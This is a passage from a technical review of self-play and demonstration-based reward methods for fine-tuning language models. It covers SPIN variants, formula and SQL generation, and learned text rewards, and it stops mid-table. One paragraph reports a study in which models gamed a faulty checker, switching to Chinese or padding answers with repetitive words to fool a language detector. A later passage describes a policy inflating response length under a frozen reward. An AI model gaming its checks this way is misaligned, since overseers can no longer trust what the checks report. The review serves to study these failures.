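T-SPIN, the method Wang, Sun and colleagues propose, adds a response y₀ from the initial model, which stays the same throughout training. It also drops p_t from the reward, leaving α log p(y). Its loss is the average of

−log σ(α[log p(y) − log p(y′)]) − β log σ(α[log p(y′) − log p(y₀)]),

with α = 1 and β = 0.1 by default. The first term ranks the demonstration above the new sample, and the second ranks the new sample above the old one.

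If the demonstration and the new sample are identical, the first term of the loss is constant, but the second still raises their shared answer above y₀. This makes sense when the model has improved. In one example, the prompt is to write a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis. The initial model responds with ten questions, such as what the organisation's mission is, but by iteration 2 the model writes a complete letter much like the demonstration.

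That letter is arguably a false negative, and T-SPIN still mostly lowers its probability. With α = 1, the first term lowers the sample's probability with weight σ(−u), where u = log p(y) − log p(y′), while the second raises it with a weight of at most 0.1. The second term can outweigh the first only when the demonstration is more than nine times as probable as the sample. Both weights depend only on the model's probabilities, so T-SPIN cannot detect a good sample. Wang, Sun and colleagues call for a filter to choose valuable samples because some new samples may no longer help training; they do not give wrong labels as a reason.

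Dropping p_t from the reward also removes SPIN's guarantee that a model matching the expert stays unchanged. Suppose the expert and the model both use one wording 80% of the time and another 20%. Under either method, the best reward gap between the two wordings is zero. In SPIN, a zero gap leaves the model unchanged. In T-SPIN, the reward is the log-probability itself, so a zero gap means equal probabilities, and the first term pulls the model towards using each wording half the time. The second term has a tenth of the weight and doesn't generally cancel this pull.

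The main experiments used 50,000 Ultrachat200k demonstrations and five iterations, numbered 0 to 4. On the Zephyr model, SPIN's average over ten tasks peaked at 41.14 at iteration 2 and fell to 40.62 by iteration 4, while T-SPIN's rose at every iteration to 43.47. Without the anchor term, T-SPIN ended at 41.79. So removing p_t from the reward accounts for about 1.2 points of T-SPIN's final advantage over SPIN, and adding the anchor accounts for about 1.7.

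The timing of the anchor's benefit doesn't fit the vanishing-gap explanation very well. The anchor added 3.1 points at iteration 1, when the samples should still have differed clearly from the demonstrations, but only 1.2 to 1.7 points at later iterations. Without the anchor, the average also kept rising after iteration 1, when the supposed instability should have grown. The anchor clearly helped, perhaps mainly by adding a second set of comparisons that were usually correct.

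### SPACE: separate scores for demonstrations and samples

SPACE, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, published shortly before T-SPIN, keeps p_t in the reward but replaces the pairwise loss with the classifier loss from the first section, an approach called noise-contrastive estimation. With equal numbers of demonstrations and samples and r(y) = log [p(y)/p_t(y)], the loss is the average of

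−log σ(r(y)) − log σ(−r(y′)).

For an identical pair, this loss has a minimum at r = 0, so the pair trains the model to keep the answer's probability where it was. In SPIN, such a pair has no effect. For a reworded pair, the first training step raises the demonstration's probability and lowers the sample's with equal weight, as SPIN does with λ = 1. SPACE uses no more information about the sample's quality than SPIN does.

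The difference appears later in training. SPIN can lower its loss by making both responses less probable, as long as the sample's probability falls faster. If the demonstration's reward falls to −1 and the sample's to −3, SPIN's loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, while SPACE's barely moves, from 1.39 to 1.36. When Wang, Chen and colleagues tracked rewards during iteration 0, SPIN lowered the reward of the demonstrations along with that of the samples, while SPACE raised it. SPACE therefore helps keep good demonstrations from losing reward, but it still penalizes good samples.

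On Mistral-7B, again with 50,000 demonstrations and iterations 0 to 4, SPIN's ten-task average peaked at 49.33 and ended at 48.57, while SPACE rose steadily to 52.43. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a theorem that a model stays at the demonstration distribution once it gets there. But Chen and colleagues had proved the same for SPIN, so the theorem cannot explain the difference. A fixed weight of 1 in the reward could explain it, because the minimum of SPACE's loss is then at the expert's distribution, not beyond it. SPACE was also 1.7 points ahead at iteration 0, when the samples came from a base model that had not yet been trained on the demonstrations.

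More samples per demonstration brought little lasting benefit. Using three samples instead of one raised the average score from 50.18 to 51.25 at iteration 0, but by iteration 2 both settings scored 51.83. Seven samples gave 51.75.

### TPAW: adaptive weights and older checkpoints

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, propose a method called TPAW that uses the model's three most recent checkpoints (saved versions) in two ways. All three supply samples, and each also serves as the old model in a SPIN-style reward. Two weights then adjust the loss:

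- If the demonstration is no more probable under the new model than under a given checkpoint, TPAW multiplies its reward by η = 6.
- Among the three checkpoints, TPAW gives more weight to those with a smaller reward gap on the pair. The weights are proportional to exp(−γm), where m is the gap and γ = 0.5.

The first weight changes the loss on an identical pair when the shared answer's reward P is zero or negative. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−5P)), which pushes the answer back up. If P is positive, the loss is log 2 and the pair contributes no gradient, as in SPIN. For a reworded pair, the upward push on the demonstration is at first six times as strong as the downward push on the sample, but the good sample still goes down.

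The second weight increases a checkpoint's weight when the gap is small, so it favours samples that resemble the demonstration rather than discounting them. The three weights also sum to one within each pair, so they cannot reduce a suspicious pair's influence relative to other pairs.

TPAW may indirectly reduce the share of false negatives, because older checkpoints tend to write worse responses, for which a negative label is more often correct. But Li and colleagues found that using more than three checkpoints slightly lowered performance, which they attribute to weaker preference signals from the early ones. They also acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations limits what TPAW can achieve.

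### How much the repairs gained

The table gives average scores at the last iteration. T-SPIN and SPACE ran for five iterations and TPAW for four. All runs except the last used 50,000 Ultrachat200k demonstrations. The last used the training set of GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The benchmark sets differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Repair | Starting model | Benchmarks | Before self-play | SPIN | Repair |
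|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN | Zephyr-7B | Ten tasks | 38.56 | 40.62 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN | Mistral-7B | Ten tasks | 42.51 | 42.32 | 45.02 |
| SPACE | Mistral-7B | Ten tasks | 48.42 | 48.57 | 52.43 |
| TPAW | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Six older tasks | 56.28 | 57.61 | 57.76 |
| TPAW | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Six newer tasks | 13.40 | 14.14 | 14.64 |
| TPAW | Llama3.1-8B | Six older tasks | 63.93 | 64.88 | 65.77 |
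| TPAW | Llama3.1-8B | Six newer tasks | 17.69 | 19.60 | 20.84 |
| TPAW | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 51.25 | 54.59 | 56.94 |

Every repair beat SPIN in every row, by 0.15 to 3.86 points. The evidence that SPIN is unstable is weaker. Its average peaked and then fell in the T-SPIN and SPACE experiments, but most of its changes between iterations were smaller than one point, and the averages have no error bars. Its average mostly levelled off in the TPAW experiments and never fell in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. SPIN's later failure on spreadsheet formulas, covered in the next section, is a clearer case.

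The GSM8K run also suggests that a model can improve even when about half of the samples used as negatives are correct, at least if the demonstrations are reliably correct. The starting model solved 51% of the test problems. If it solved the training problems at a similar rate, about half of the first samples had the right final answer and still counted as negatives. SPIN nevertheless gained 3.3 points over four iterations and TPAW gained 5.7. Since a program can check GSM8K's final answers, one could repeat the experiment with the correct samples removed from the negatives, as in the grid world, to measure how much the wrong labels reduce the improvement.

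## Spreadsheet formulas: measuring and down-weighting correct answers labelled as negatives

Running a spreadsheet formula shows whether it gives the same result as the reference formula. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) uses this check to find the correct samples that SPIN treats as negatives and reduce their weight in the loss. The paper's figures can also be used to estimate how many of SPIN's negative labels are wrong.

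In this task, the model receives a table and a question, such as "What is the highest Q4 sales among Premium category products?", and writes a formula that answers it. The 70,799 pairs of questions and reference formulas come from *NL2Formula* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), and the reference formulas serve as the demonstrations. Xie first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the training pairs and then ran four iterations of self-play, numbered 0 to 3.

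### Two correct formulas that swap roles

Suppose the reference formula for one question is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. Both add the same five cells, but SPIN raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. For another question, the reference may use plus signs and the model SUM, so SPIN does the opposite. Xie calls these updates contradictory gradients and argues that they destabilise training.

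The contradiction is less harmful than it sounds. Let f be the share of references that use SUM and m the share of the model's samples that do, and suppose that the choice of form doesn't depend on the question. Pairs that raise SUM then occur at a rate of f(1 − m), and pairs that lower it occur at a rate of m(1 − f). At the start of an iteration every pair has the same weight, so the net push towards SUM is proportional to

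f(1 − m) − m(1 − f) = f − m.

The opposing updates cancel on average once the model uses SUM as often as the references do. If both use it 80% of the time, 32% of the pairs compare the two forms. These pairs add noise but don't push the model steadily towards wrong answers. When the two rates differ, the updates push the model to use each form as often as the references do.

### Sorting samples by their results

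FormulaSPIN runs each sample on its table and puts it into one of three groups:

- **Trivial** samples are identical to the reference or fail to run. They get weight 0.
- **Coarse** samples run but give a different result from the reference. They get weight 1.
- **Fine** samples give the same result in a different form. They get a weight w between 0 and 0.25.

The loss for each pair is the SPIN loss multiplied by this weight. Xie sets w at each iteration to

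w = 0.25 × (number of fine samples) / (number of fine and coarse samples).

The maximum of 0.25 therefore applies only when no wrong results remain.

Giving identical copies zero weight has no effect, because their gradient under SPIN is already zero. Formulas that fail to run are real failures, and oracle filtering in the grid world would have kept them as negatives. Xie drops them because their errors are too varied to give a consistent gradient, and because the fine-tuned model's formulas already run about 97% of the time.

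Fine samples are the false negatives, but Xie keeps a small penalty on them so that the model prefers the usual form of a formula to a long-winded one. Xie also argues that SPIN's convergence guarantee still holds with the new weights, so that only a model matching the reference distribution minimises the loss. This cannot be right when w is zero, because a model that always gets the right result produces no coarse samples, and training stops whichever forms it uses. Stopping there is good if the goal is correct formulas. A positive w adds the goal of imitating the references.

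### How many of the negatives are correct

Xie reports the quality of the training samples at each iteration. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those figures, and the implied w assumes that syntax errors account for all the samples that failed to run.

| Iteration | Identical to reference (%) | Same result as reference (%) | Syntax errors (%) | Correct share of non-identical samples (%) | Implied w |
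|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4 | 83.9 | 4.6 | 44 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 73.8 | 85.6 | 3.3 | 45 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 75.2 | 87.4 | 2.5 | 49 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 76.1 | 88.3 | 1.8 | 51 | 0.138 |

At iteration 0, 28.6% of the samples differ from the reference, including 12.5% of all samples that give the same result as the reference. Only the samples that differ affect SPIN's gradient, and about 44% of them are false negatives. This share rises to about 51% by iteration 3 as the generator improves. The good share α, which also counts identical copies, rises from 0.84 to 0.88.

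These samples had passed a filter that removed candidates the model had low confidence in. The filter doesn't seem to affect the estimate much, because the same arithmetic on the unfiltered test answers gives 41% for the supervised model and 49% for the final one.

A more serious problem is that a wrong formula can give the right result on one table by chance. Database queries give a rough idea of how often this happens. In *SPFT-SQL*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases. The model scored 83.5% when its queries had to match the reference result on one version of the database, but 79.2% when they had to match it on several. If formulas had the same gap of 4.3 points, the estimate for iteration 0 would fall from 44% to about 29%.

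Based on the figures, w also seems to barely change. Xie describes a curriculum in which w starts low, while most results are wrong, and rises as the model improves. But correct samples already outnumber wrong ones at iteration 0, so w starts at about 0.13 and ends at about 0.14. Even so, it reduces the false negatives' share of the total weight at iteration 0 to about 12%, compared with 44% in plain SPIN.

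### What the weights change

Xie measures the percentage of test answers that are identical to the reference (exact match) and the percentage that give the same result (execution accuracy). The last column is the difference between the two.

| Training | Weight of fine samples | Exact match | Execution accuracy | Correct in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | None | 68.2 | 81.1 | 12.9 |
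| Plain SPIN | 1 | 70.6 | 82.4 | 11.8 |
| FormulaSPIN, fixed weight | 0 | 70.1 | 86.9 | 16.8 |
| FormulaSPIN, fixed weight | 0.10 | 72.3 | 85.4 | 13.1 |
| FormulaSPIN, adaptive weight | About 0.13 to 0.14 | 74.9 | 87.1 | 12.2 |

The full method beats plain SPIN by 4.7 points on execution accuracy, and setting the weight on correct samples to zero accounts for 4.5 of them. Adding the adaptive penalty raises exact match by 4.8 points but execution accuracy by only 0.2. With about 10,000 test questions, the standard error of each accuracy is roughly 0.3 points, so the 0.2 gain could easily be chance. Dropping the correct samples therefore seems nearly sufficient for correctness, while the penalty mostly makes the model write correct answers in the same style as the references.

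Plain SPIN also trains on formulas that fail to run, while the zero-weight version drops them, so the 4.5-point difference may not come entirely from the false negatives. It is also hard to explain why a fixed weight of 0.10 gives lower execution accuracy than either a weight of zero or the slightly larger adaptive weight. Xie averages the main results over three random seeds but doesn't report how much they vary. If training runs typically differ by a point or two, that variation would explain the low accuracy at 0.10, but it would also leave little evidence that the adaptive weight is better than a fixed one.

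Xie's explanation of plain SPIN's failure has a similar weakness. Plain SPIN's exact match rose from 68.5 at iteration 0 to 71.9 at iteration 1, then fell to 71.1 and 70.6. Xie attributes the failure to penalising correct formulas, noise from syntax errors and the mixing of correctness with style, but ran no experiment to separate these causes. Exact match is also a poor measure of the harm, because penalising correct alternatives should, if anything, push the model towards the reference's form. Execution accuracy would be more informative, but Xie reports it only for plain SPIN's last iteration.

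Plain SPIN still ended above the supervised model on both measures, so calling this a failure is also too strong. It gained 3.4 points of exact match in an iteration where about 45% of the non-identical negatives were correct. This result and the GSM8K result in the previous section show that a model can improve despite many wrong labels.

The paper has a single author, and some of its figures disagree. For example, FormulaSPIN's exact match at iteration 0 is 70.1 in the main results but 68.5 in the comparison with plain SPIN. The reported rate of syntax errors is 4.6% for the first samples in one place and 10% to 12% for early samples in another. The large gain in execution accuracy from dropping correct answers from the negatives is more credible than the finer comparisons, but it needs replication.

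Xie also doesn't compare FormulaSPIN with reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, the obvious alternative when a program can run every answer.

### When the sample is better than the reference

The argument for the small penalty depends on the reference usually having the better form. Xie inspected 500 random examples and judged that about 18.3% of the reference formulas could be more concise or idiomatic. For example, one reference adds up the values that meet a condition by multiplying two columns inside SUMPRODUCT, while the supervised model uses the simpler SUMIF.

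This is less surprising given how Zhao and colleagues built the dataset. They wrote rules that convert SQL database queries into formulas, and added arithmetic formulas by hand from another dataset. The conversion rules therefore produced most of the "expert" demonstrations and largely determined the dataset's style.

A second set of figures suggests that the model's form is often better when both formulas are correct. Xie built preference data for direct preference optimisation by pairing each reference with a formula from the supervised model. Xie labelled the reference as preferred if the two results differed, and otherwise had GPT-4.1 choose the formula that was clearer, shorter or more efficient. The model's formula was preferred in 28.8% of all pairs. That is about two-thirds of the pairs with matching results, assuming that Xie left out identical formulas and that about 44% of the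 remaining pairs matched. GPT-4.1 may be biased towards formulas written by another language model, but this still undermines the claim that the references usually have the better form.

A formula's form sometimes matters to the user. For the question about Premium products, the supervised model combined MAX and IF, which requires a special key combination in older versions of Excel. FormulaSPIN produced the reference's MAXIFS, which doesn't. But a penalty based only on whether a formula differs from the reference is the same whether the difference makes the formula better or worse.

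FormulaSPIN also improved results on 2,167 examples from real spreadsheets, as it had on the converted data, raising exact match from 63.4 to 69.1 and execution accuracy from 71.7 to 78.5. Xie doesn't report results for these examples with the penalty's weight set to zero, so we don't know how much the penalty contributed.

### The same problem in database queries

Xie argues that false negatives of this kind are specific to formulas, because differently written SQL queries rarely return identical results. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that most formulas in the dataset began as SQL queries. Zhang and colleagues also report the opposite, that plain SPIN penalized many valid queries. They gave a pair weight 0 if its two queries returned the same result and weight 1 otherwise. This weighting is close to FormulaSPIN with w = 0.

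Plain SPIN hurt accuracy much more here than with formulas. It lowered the accuracy of all six models on BIRD, a harder database benchmark, by 7 to 21 points. On Spider's development set, it lowered the accuracy of five of the six.

False negatives are probably not the only cause. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 5.5 points on Spider and 16.7 on BIRD, although one might expect more false negatives and more harm on Spider, where it started at 83.5% compared with 51.5% on BIRD. Exact copies of the demonstrations, which do no harm, may be more common on Spider's easier questions. Zhang and colleagues also blame overfitting, because SPIN trains repeatedly on the same questions.

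Their own method starts by generating new questions and queries, which addresses the overfitting. When they removed this stage but kept self-play with zero weight on the false negatives, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 54.2% on BIRD, compared with 34.8% for plain SPIN. Removing the false negatives may have prevented much of the damage in this setting, but the method also pairs its strongest model with its weakest, so the difference cannot be attributed to the weights alone. Self-play added little once the model had trained on the new data, raising its score from 60.3% to 61.0%.

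### Checkers that reject correct answers

False negatives also occur in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each of the model's answers to determine the reward. There, the wrong labels come from faulty checks rather than from a rule that every sample is negative. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of the answers that one rule-based mathematics checker rejected were correct, close to the 44% estimate for formulas. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, lists that study's final score as 51.82 with the false negatives and 54.46 after repairing them.

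Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, studied how faulty tests affect training for programming. When they added training problems whose tests rejected the official solution or could not be verified, the model's performance on the evaluation problems levelled off lower than without them. They show this in a curve but give no figures in the text. They suspect that the model learned to discard correct algorithms that it then needed for similar problems.

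That explanation requires tests that reject a correct algorithm but accept some other answer to the same problem. The method scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to that problem, so if all of them fail, none has any effect. The added problems may also have included tests that accept wrong programs, since some were unverified. The result is therefore only loose evidence about false negatives.

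Controlled experiments suggest that false negatives do less lasting harm when the model can learn to avoid them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. Both models learned to avoid the mark and eventually performed nearly as well as they did with an accurate checker. Even a checker that rejected every English answer only delayed training. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model cannot learn anything useful from it.

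The model is less able to adapt under plain SPIN because it cannot predict which of several correct formulas the reference will use, whereas it can learn to avoid a formatting mark.

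## Text reward models that change what counts as positive or negative

Unlike formulas, most text has no result that a program can compare, so researchers have looked for other ways to stop a text reward model from learning who wrote a response. Sun and van der Schaar take the positives from the fine-tuned model instead of the expert. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) count a sample as positive if it reaches the expert's final answer. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) present PARED, which keeps the usual labels but shows the classifier only eight measurements of each response.

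| Design | Positives | Negatives | Classifier's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | Demonstrations | Samples | Full text |
| Fine-tuned positives | Samples from the fine-tuned model | Samples from the initial model | Full text |
| Answer agreement | Demonstrations, and samples with the expert's answer | Samples with another answer, and corrupted demonstrations | Full text |
| PARED | Demonstrations | Samples | Eight features |

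### Samples from the fine-tuned model as positives

Sun and van der Schaar's method first fine-tunes a model on the demonstrations with supervised learning. The initial and fine-tuned models then both answer the training prompts, and the reward model learns to tell their answers apart. The demonstrations affect the reward only through the fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuned model was trained from the initial one, their answers are similar in style, so the reward model has fewer stylistic cues to an answer's source.

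They tested this on two tasks from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained GPT-2 with 25,600 demonstrations written by GPT-4 for the harmless task, and Gemma 2B with 42,700 for the helpful task. To test a reward, they drew N responses from the fine-tuned model, kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N selection) and used a publicly available reward model to compare it with the response the fine-tuned model gives without random sampling. The table gives the selected response's win rate in per cent on the harmless task.

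| Positives | Negatives | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's samples | Initial model's samples | 59.4 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| Demonstrations | Initial model's samples | 40.1 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model's samples | 39.9 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| Responses people preferred | Responses people rejected | 56.5 | 71.0 | 73.5 |

When reward models were trained with demonstrations as positives, using them to pick from more responses gave worse results. A random reward would have left the win rate flat, so these reward models must have ranked the model's responses roughly in reverse.

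False negatives are probably not the main reason these rewards failed. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 presumably wrote few replies as good as GPT-4's, so most negative labels in the second row should be right. In the third row many should be wrong, because the fine-tuned GPT-2 outscored GPT-4 (1.785 to 1.704 on the judge's scale). Yet the two rewards failed almost equally badly, and the 2.6-point difference at N = 50 is within the reported uncertainty. The experiment is strong evidence that source cues can ruin a reward, but weaker evidence about the harm from wrong labels.

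Because both models' probabilities are known, the optimal new reward can also be computed exactly as log p_tuned(y) − log p_initial(y), without training a classifier. Selecting with this formula gave a win rate of 83.5% at N = 50, slightly above the trained classifier's 80.5%, but it requires keeping two or three language models in memory.

Sun and van der Schaar also used GPT-4 as a judge, counting a win only if it chose the same response in both orders. On the harmless task, best-of-N selection with their reward won 42.2% of comparisons against selection with a reward trained on human preferences, lost 22.7%, and tied the rest. On the helpful task, it won 31.8% and lost 38.3%. A reward trained on demonstrations alone was about as useful as one trained on human preferences, at least for these small models.

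### When fine-tuning barely improves the model

Every sample from the initial model still counts as a negative, however good it is. The reward favours quality only because good responses are more common among the positives. If the two models write in the same style and have good shares α₀ before fine-tuning and α₁ after it, the reward gap between good and bad responses is

log [α₁/(1 − α₁)] − log [α₀/(1 − α₀)].

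The design works well if fine-tuning helps. Suppose fine-tuning changes the strong generator's proportions in the three-type example from 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15. The gap between good and bad responses in the model's style is then 1.08, compared with 0.47 when the demonstrations are the positives. The gap between good responses in the two styles falls from 3.75 to 1.00.

If fine-tuning changes nothing, every reward is zero. A more likely failure is that it changes the style of responses but not their quality. Suppose 60% of responses in each style are good, both before and after fine-tuning, while the share in the expert's style rises from 10% to 80%. The gap for quality is zero and the gap for style is 3.58, so the reward measures only style.

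Something like this happened when Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3-4B on 4,000 demonstrations from GPT-5.1. A judge preferred the fine-tuned model's response 264 times and the initial model's 263 times, but the fine-tuned model's responses were much more like the demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, a classifier ranked a random demonstration above a random sample 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, a newly trained classifier did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Nobody trained a reward to separate the two models' samples, but it would have picked up clear differences that, according to the judge, didn't improve quality.

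A model gains little from imitating demonstrations that are no better than its own samples. Sun and van der Schaar's design is therefore most reliable when the initial model is weak, but false negatives are already rare in that case.

### Counting matching answers as positive

Fanconi and colleagues work with reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions that end in a short answer. They relabel a model's trace as positive if its answer matches the one in the expert's trace for the same prompt, and otherwise keep it as a negative. They also add corrupted copies of the expert's traces to the negatives, so that writing like the expert no longer guarantees a positive label.

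Suppose the expert's answer to a word problem is 18 and the model writes eight traces, the number Fanconi and colleagues use per prompt. Six end in 18, but one of those six contains two errors that cancel out. Adding one corrupted copy of the expert's trace gives the following labels.

| Traces | Number | Usual label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's trace | 1 | Positive | Positive |
| Sample, right answer and sound reasoning | 5 | Negative | Positive |
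| Sample, right answer but errors that cancel | 1 | Negative | Positive |
| Sample, wrong answer | 2 | Negative | Negative |
| Corrupted copy of the expert's trace | 1 | Absent | Negative |

The usual rule mislabels the five sound samples. The new rule corrects all five but introduces one error by labeling the trace with cancelling errors positive. It also makes labels less predictable from who wrote the text, which fully determines the label under the usual rule. With the new rule, one of the expert's two texts and six of the model's eight are positive.

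The reward model is a language model that outputs a score at each token it is trained on, based on the prompt and the trace so far. Fanconi and colleagues trained it on the last token only, every fifteenth token, or every token. They then alternated between updating the reward model and using its scores to train the policy by reinforcement learning.

People wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K, and language models wrote those for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and MedReason, a set of medical questions. Doctors checked the quality of the MedReason demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of test questions that a single sample answers correctly, with the reward trained on the last token. The final column is for a policy trained with an outcome verifier, which rewards correct answers directly.

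| Task | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Answer agreement | Outcome verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
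| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned reward beats supervised fine-tuning by about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K. On the other two tasks the differences are small and mostly within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on the human solutions may have widened the GSM8K gap by making the models worse at that task, but the comparison doesn't include the starting models' scores, which are needed to check this.

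A separate experiment on GSM8K with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B isolates the effect of the new labels. Adding answer agreement raised the share of problems the policy solved from 31% to 56%, and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. The accuracy gain has two possible sources, because moving good samples into the positives removes false negatives and also puts the model's own style among both the positives and the negatives. Dropping those samples instead, as oracle filtering did in the grid world, would only remove the false negatives, so comparing the two methods would show how much each effect contributes.

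Corrupted traces barely changed the trained policy's accuracy, which stayed between 56% and 58%, but they made the reward better at choosing among samples. Best-of-N selection raised the policy's accuracy by 8 points without them and by 10 to 18 points with them, depending on the corruption.

Training on every token was much less stable. On GSM8K it left Qwen2.5-7B at 38.4%, far below supervised fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues suspect that it amplifies the classifier's mistakes. It also reintroduces false negatives for individual steps, because if a trace goes wrong at its eighth step, the seven sound steps before it get negative labels too.

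### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that answer agreement can miss hidden errors. The risk is greatest with multiple-choice questions, such as those in MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options. If a model reasons soundly on half the questions and guesses among ten options on the rest, 5% of its traces reach the right answer by luck. These make up about 9% of the samples that the new rule moves into the positives. With four options, that share would be 20%.

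The corruptions partly counteract this on GSM8K. One of them flips an arithmetic sign in the expert's working, which can leave the final answer unchanged. When it does, the reward model has to reject a trace with a correct answer because one step is wrong. For the other two tasks, ChatGPT-5.2 wrote the corrupted traces by arguing for each wrong option. These traces always end in a wrong answer, so they cannot teach the reward model to reject a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. They may also let the reward model recognize negatives by their source, since ChatGPT-5.2's phrasing appears only in the negatives.

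Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether a sharp drop in the reward shows where a trace goes wrong. In the best case, the largest drop fell within seven tokens of the error 86% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. But the test errors were changed signs and numbers, the same kinds of error the reward model was trained on, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds, such as a sound calculation that answers a different question.

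### When the expert is wrong

A wrong expert answer reverses the labels. Samples with the right answer become negatives, while samples that repeat the expert's mistake become positives.

This matters more as the model improves. Suppose the expert is wrong on 5% of prompts, the model is right with probability α on every prompt, and the model never makes the same mistake as the expert. The share of disagreeing samples that are actually right is then

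0.05α / (1 − α + 0.05α).

Under answer agreement, 7% of the model's negatives are wrong when α is 0.60, 31% when α is 0.90 and 83% when α is 0.99. Under the usual rule, the shares are 60%, 90% and 99%. Answer agreement is better at every level, but when the model is much more reliable than its expert, most of the model's remaining negatives are still false.

The same comparison of answers could also serve as the reward. When the expert's answer is correct, agreeing with it is the same as passing a verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their setting as one without an external verifier. Training on the verifier's reward gave better results in all nine rows of the table. A developer who wants a better policy could therefore skip the reward model for tasks like these.

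The learned reward is more useful after training, when new questions come without an expert's answer. Using it to choose the best of 16 samples improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. But simply taking the most common answer can work better. For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers added 15.6 points, while choosing by the reward trained on the last token added 11.3. Combining the two methods, by weighting each answer's vote by that reward, added 16.4.

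### Showing the classifier only eight features

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations) turns each response into eight numbers. Two are ratings of the response's helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1 to 10, by Gemma 3-27B, a separate language model. Five are the shares of five topics, which a statistical model infers from the response's words. The last is the response's length. The classifier is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has only 44 weights and a constant. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's output.

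A good sample still gets a negative label, but its wording matters much less. If a demonstration and a sample have the same eight numbers, the classifier must give them the same score, so their opposite labels offset each other. In the three-type example with the strong generator, if the features captured quality but not style, the gap between good and bad responses in the model's style would rise from 0.47 to 2.54, the same gap as if both sources wrote in one style.

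With so few weights, the classifier can also memorise little about individual demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues show that if the samples and demonstrations have the same averages for all the features, squares and products, the classifier's best weights are all zero, so every response gets the same reward.

Layout, punctuation and favourite phrases affect the reward only if they change one of the eight numbers. Some probably do. A stock phrase for refusals could change the topic shares, and Gemma may rate some styles more highly than others. Another test suggests that authorship still matters. The classifiers ranked GPT-5.1's demonstrations above samples from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, 87.5% of the time. When the samples also came from GPT-5.1, written with neutral instructions instead of the demonstration instructions, the classifiers ranked the demonstrations higher 67.6%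 of the time. Part of the difference may reflect GPT-5.1's better answers, but part is likely to be style.

PARED deliberately includes length as a source cue, and length caused the clearest failure. Wiliński and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on a reward fitted once and then frozen. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. When they refitted the classifier on recent samples throughout training, the average reached only 648. The policy's win rate against the initial model was 58.1% with the frozen reward and 85.8% with the refitted one. Without length among the features, the win rates were 83.7% with the frozen reward and 84.6% with the refitted one, so the choice of features mattered as much as the refitting.

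The restriction also hides differences in quality. An invented citation lowers the reward only if Gemma detects it and gives a lower rating. Two responses with the same ratings, topics and length get the same reward even if one of them is false. PARED therefore needs a model that can already judge quality, and its reward can't distinguish good responses from bad ones any better than that model can.

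### Does the contrast add anything to the ratings?

A developer could use the average of the already available ratings as the reward and ignore the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues included this as a baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B on HH-RLHF prompts with 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, and fitted a separate classifier for each audience. Another baseline, direct preference optimisation, had access to the full text and used demonstrations as preferred responses and saved samples from Qwen as rejected ones. The table gives percentage win rates against each initial model, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash and excluding ties.

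| Training | Qwen, from initial model | Qwen, after fine-tuning | Gemma, from initial model | Gemma, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
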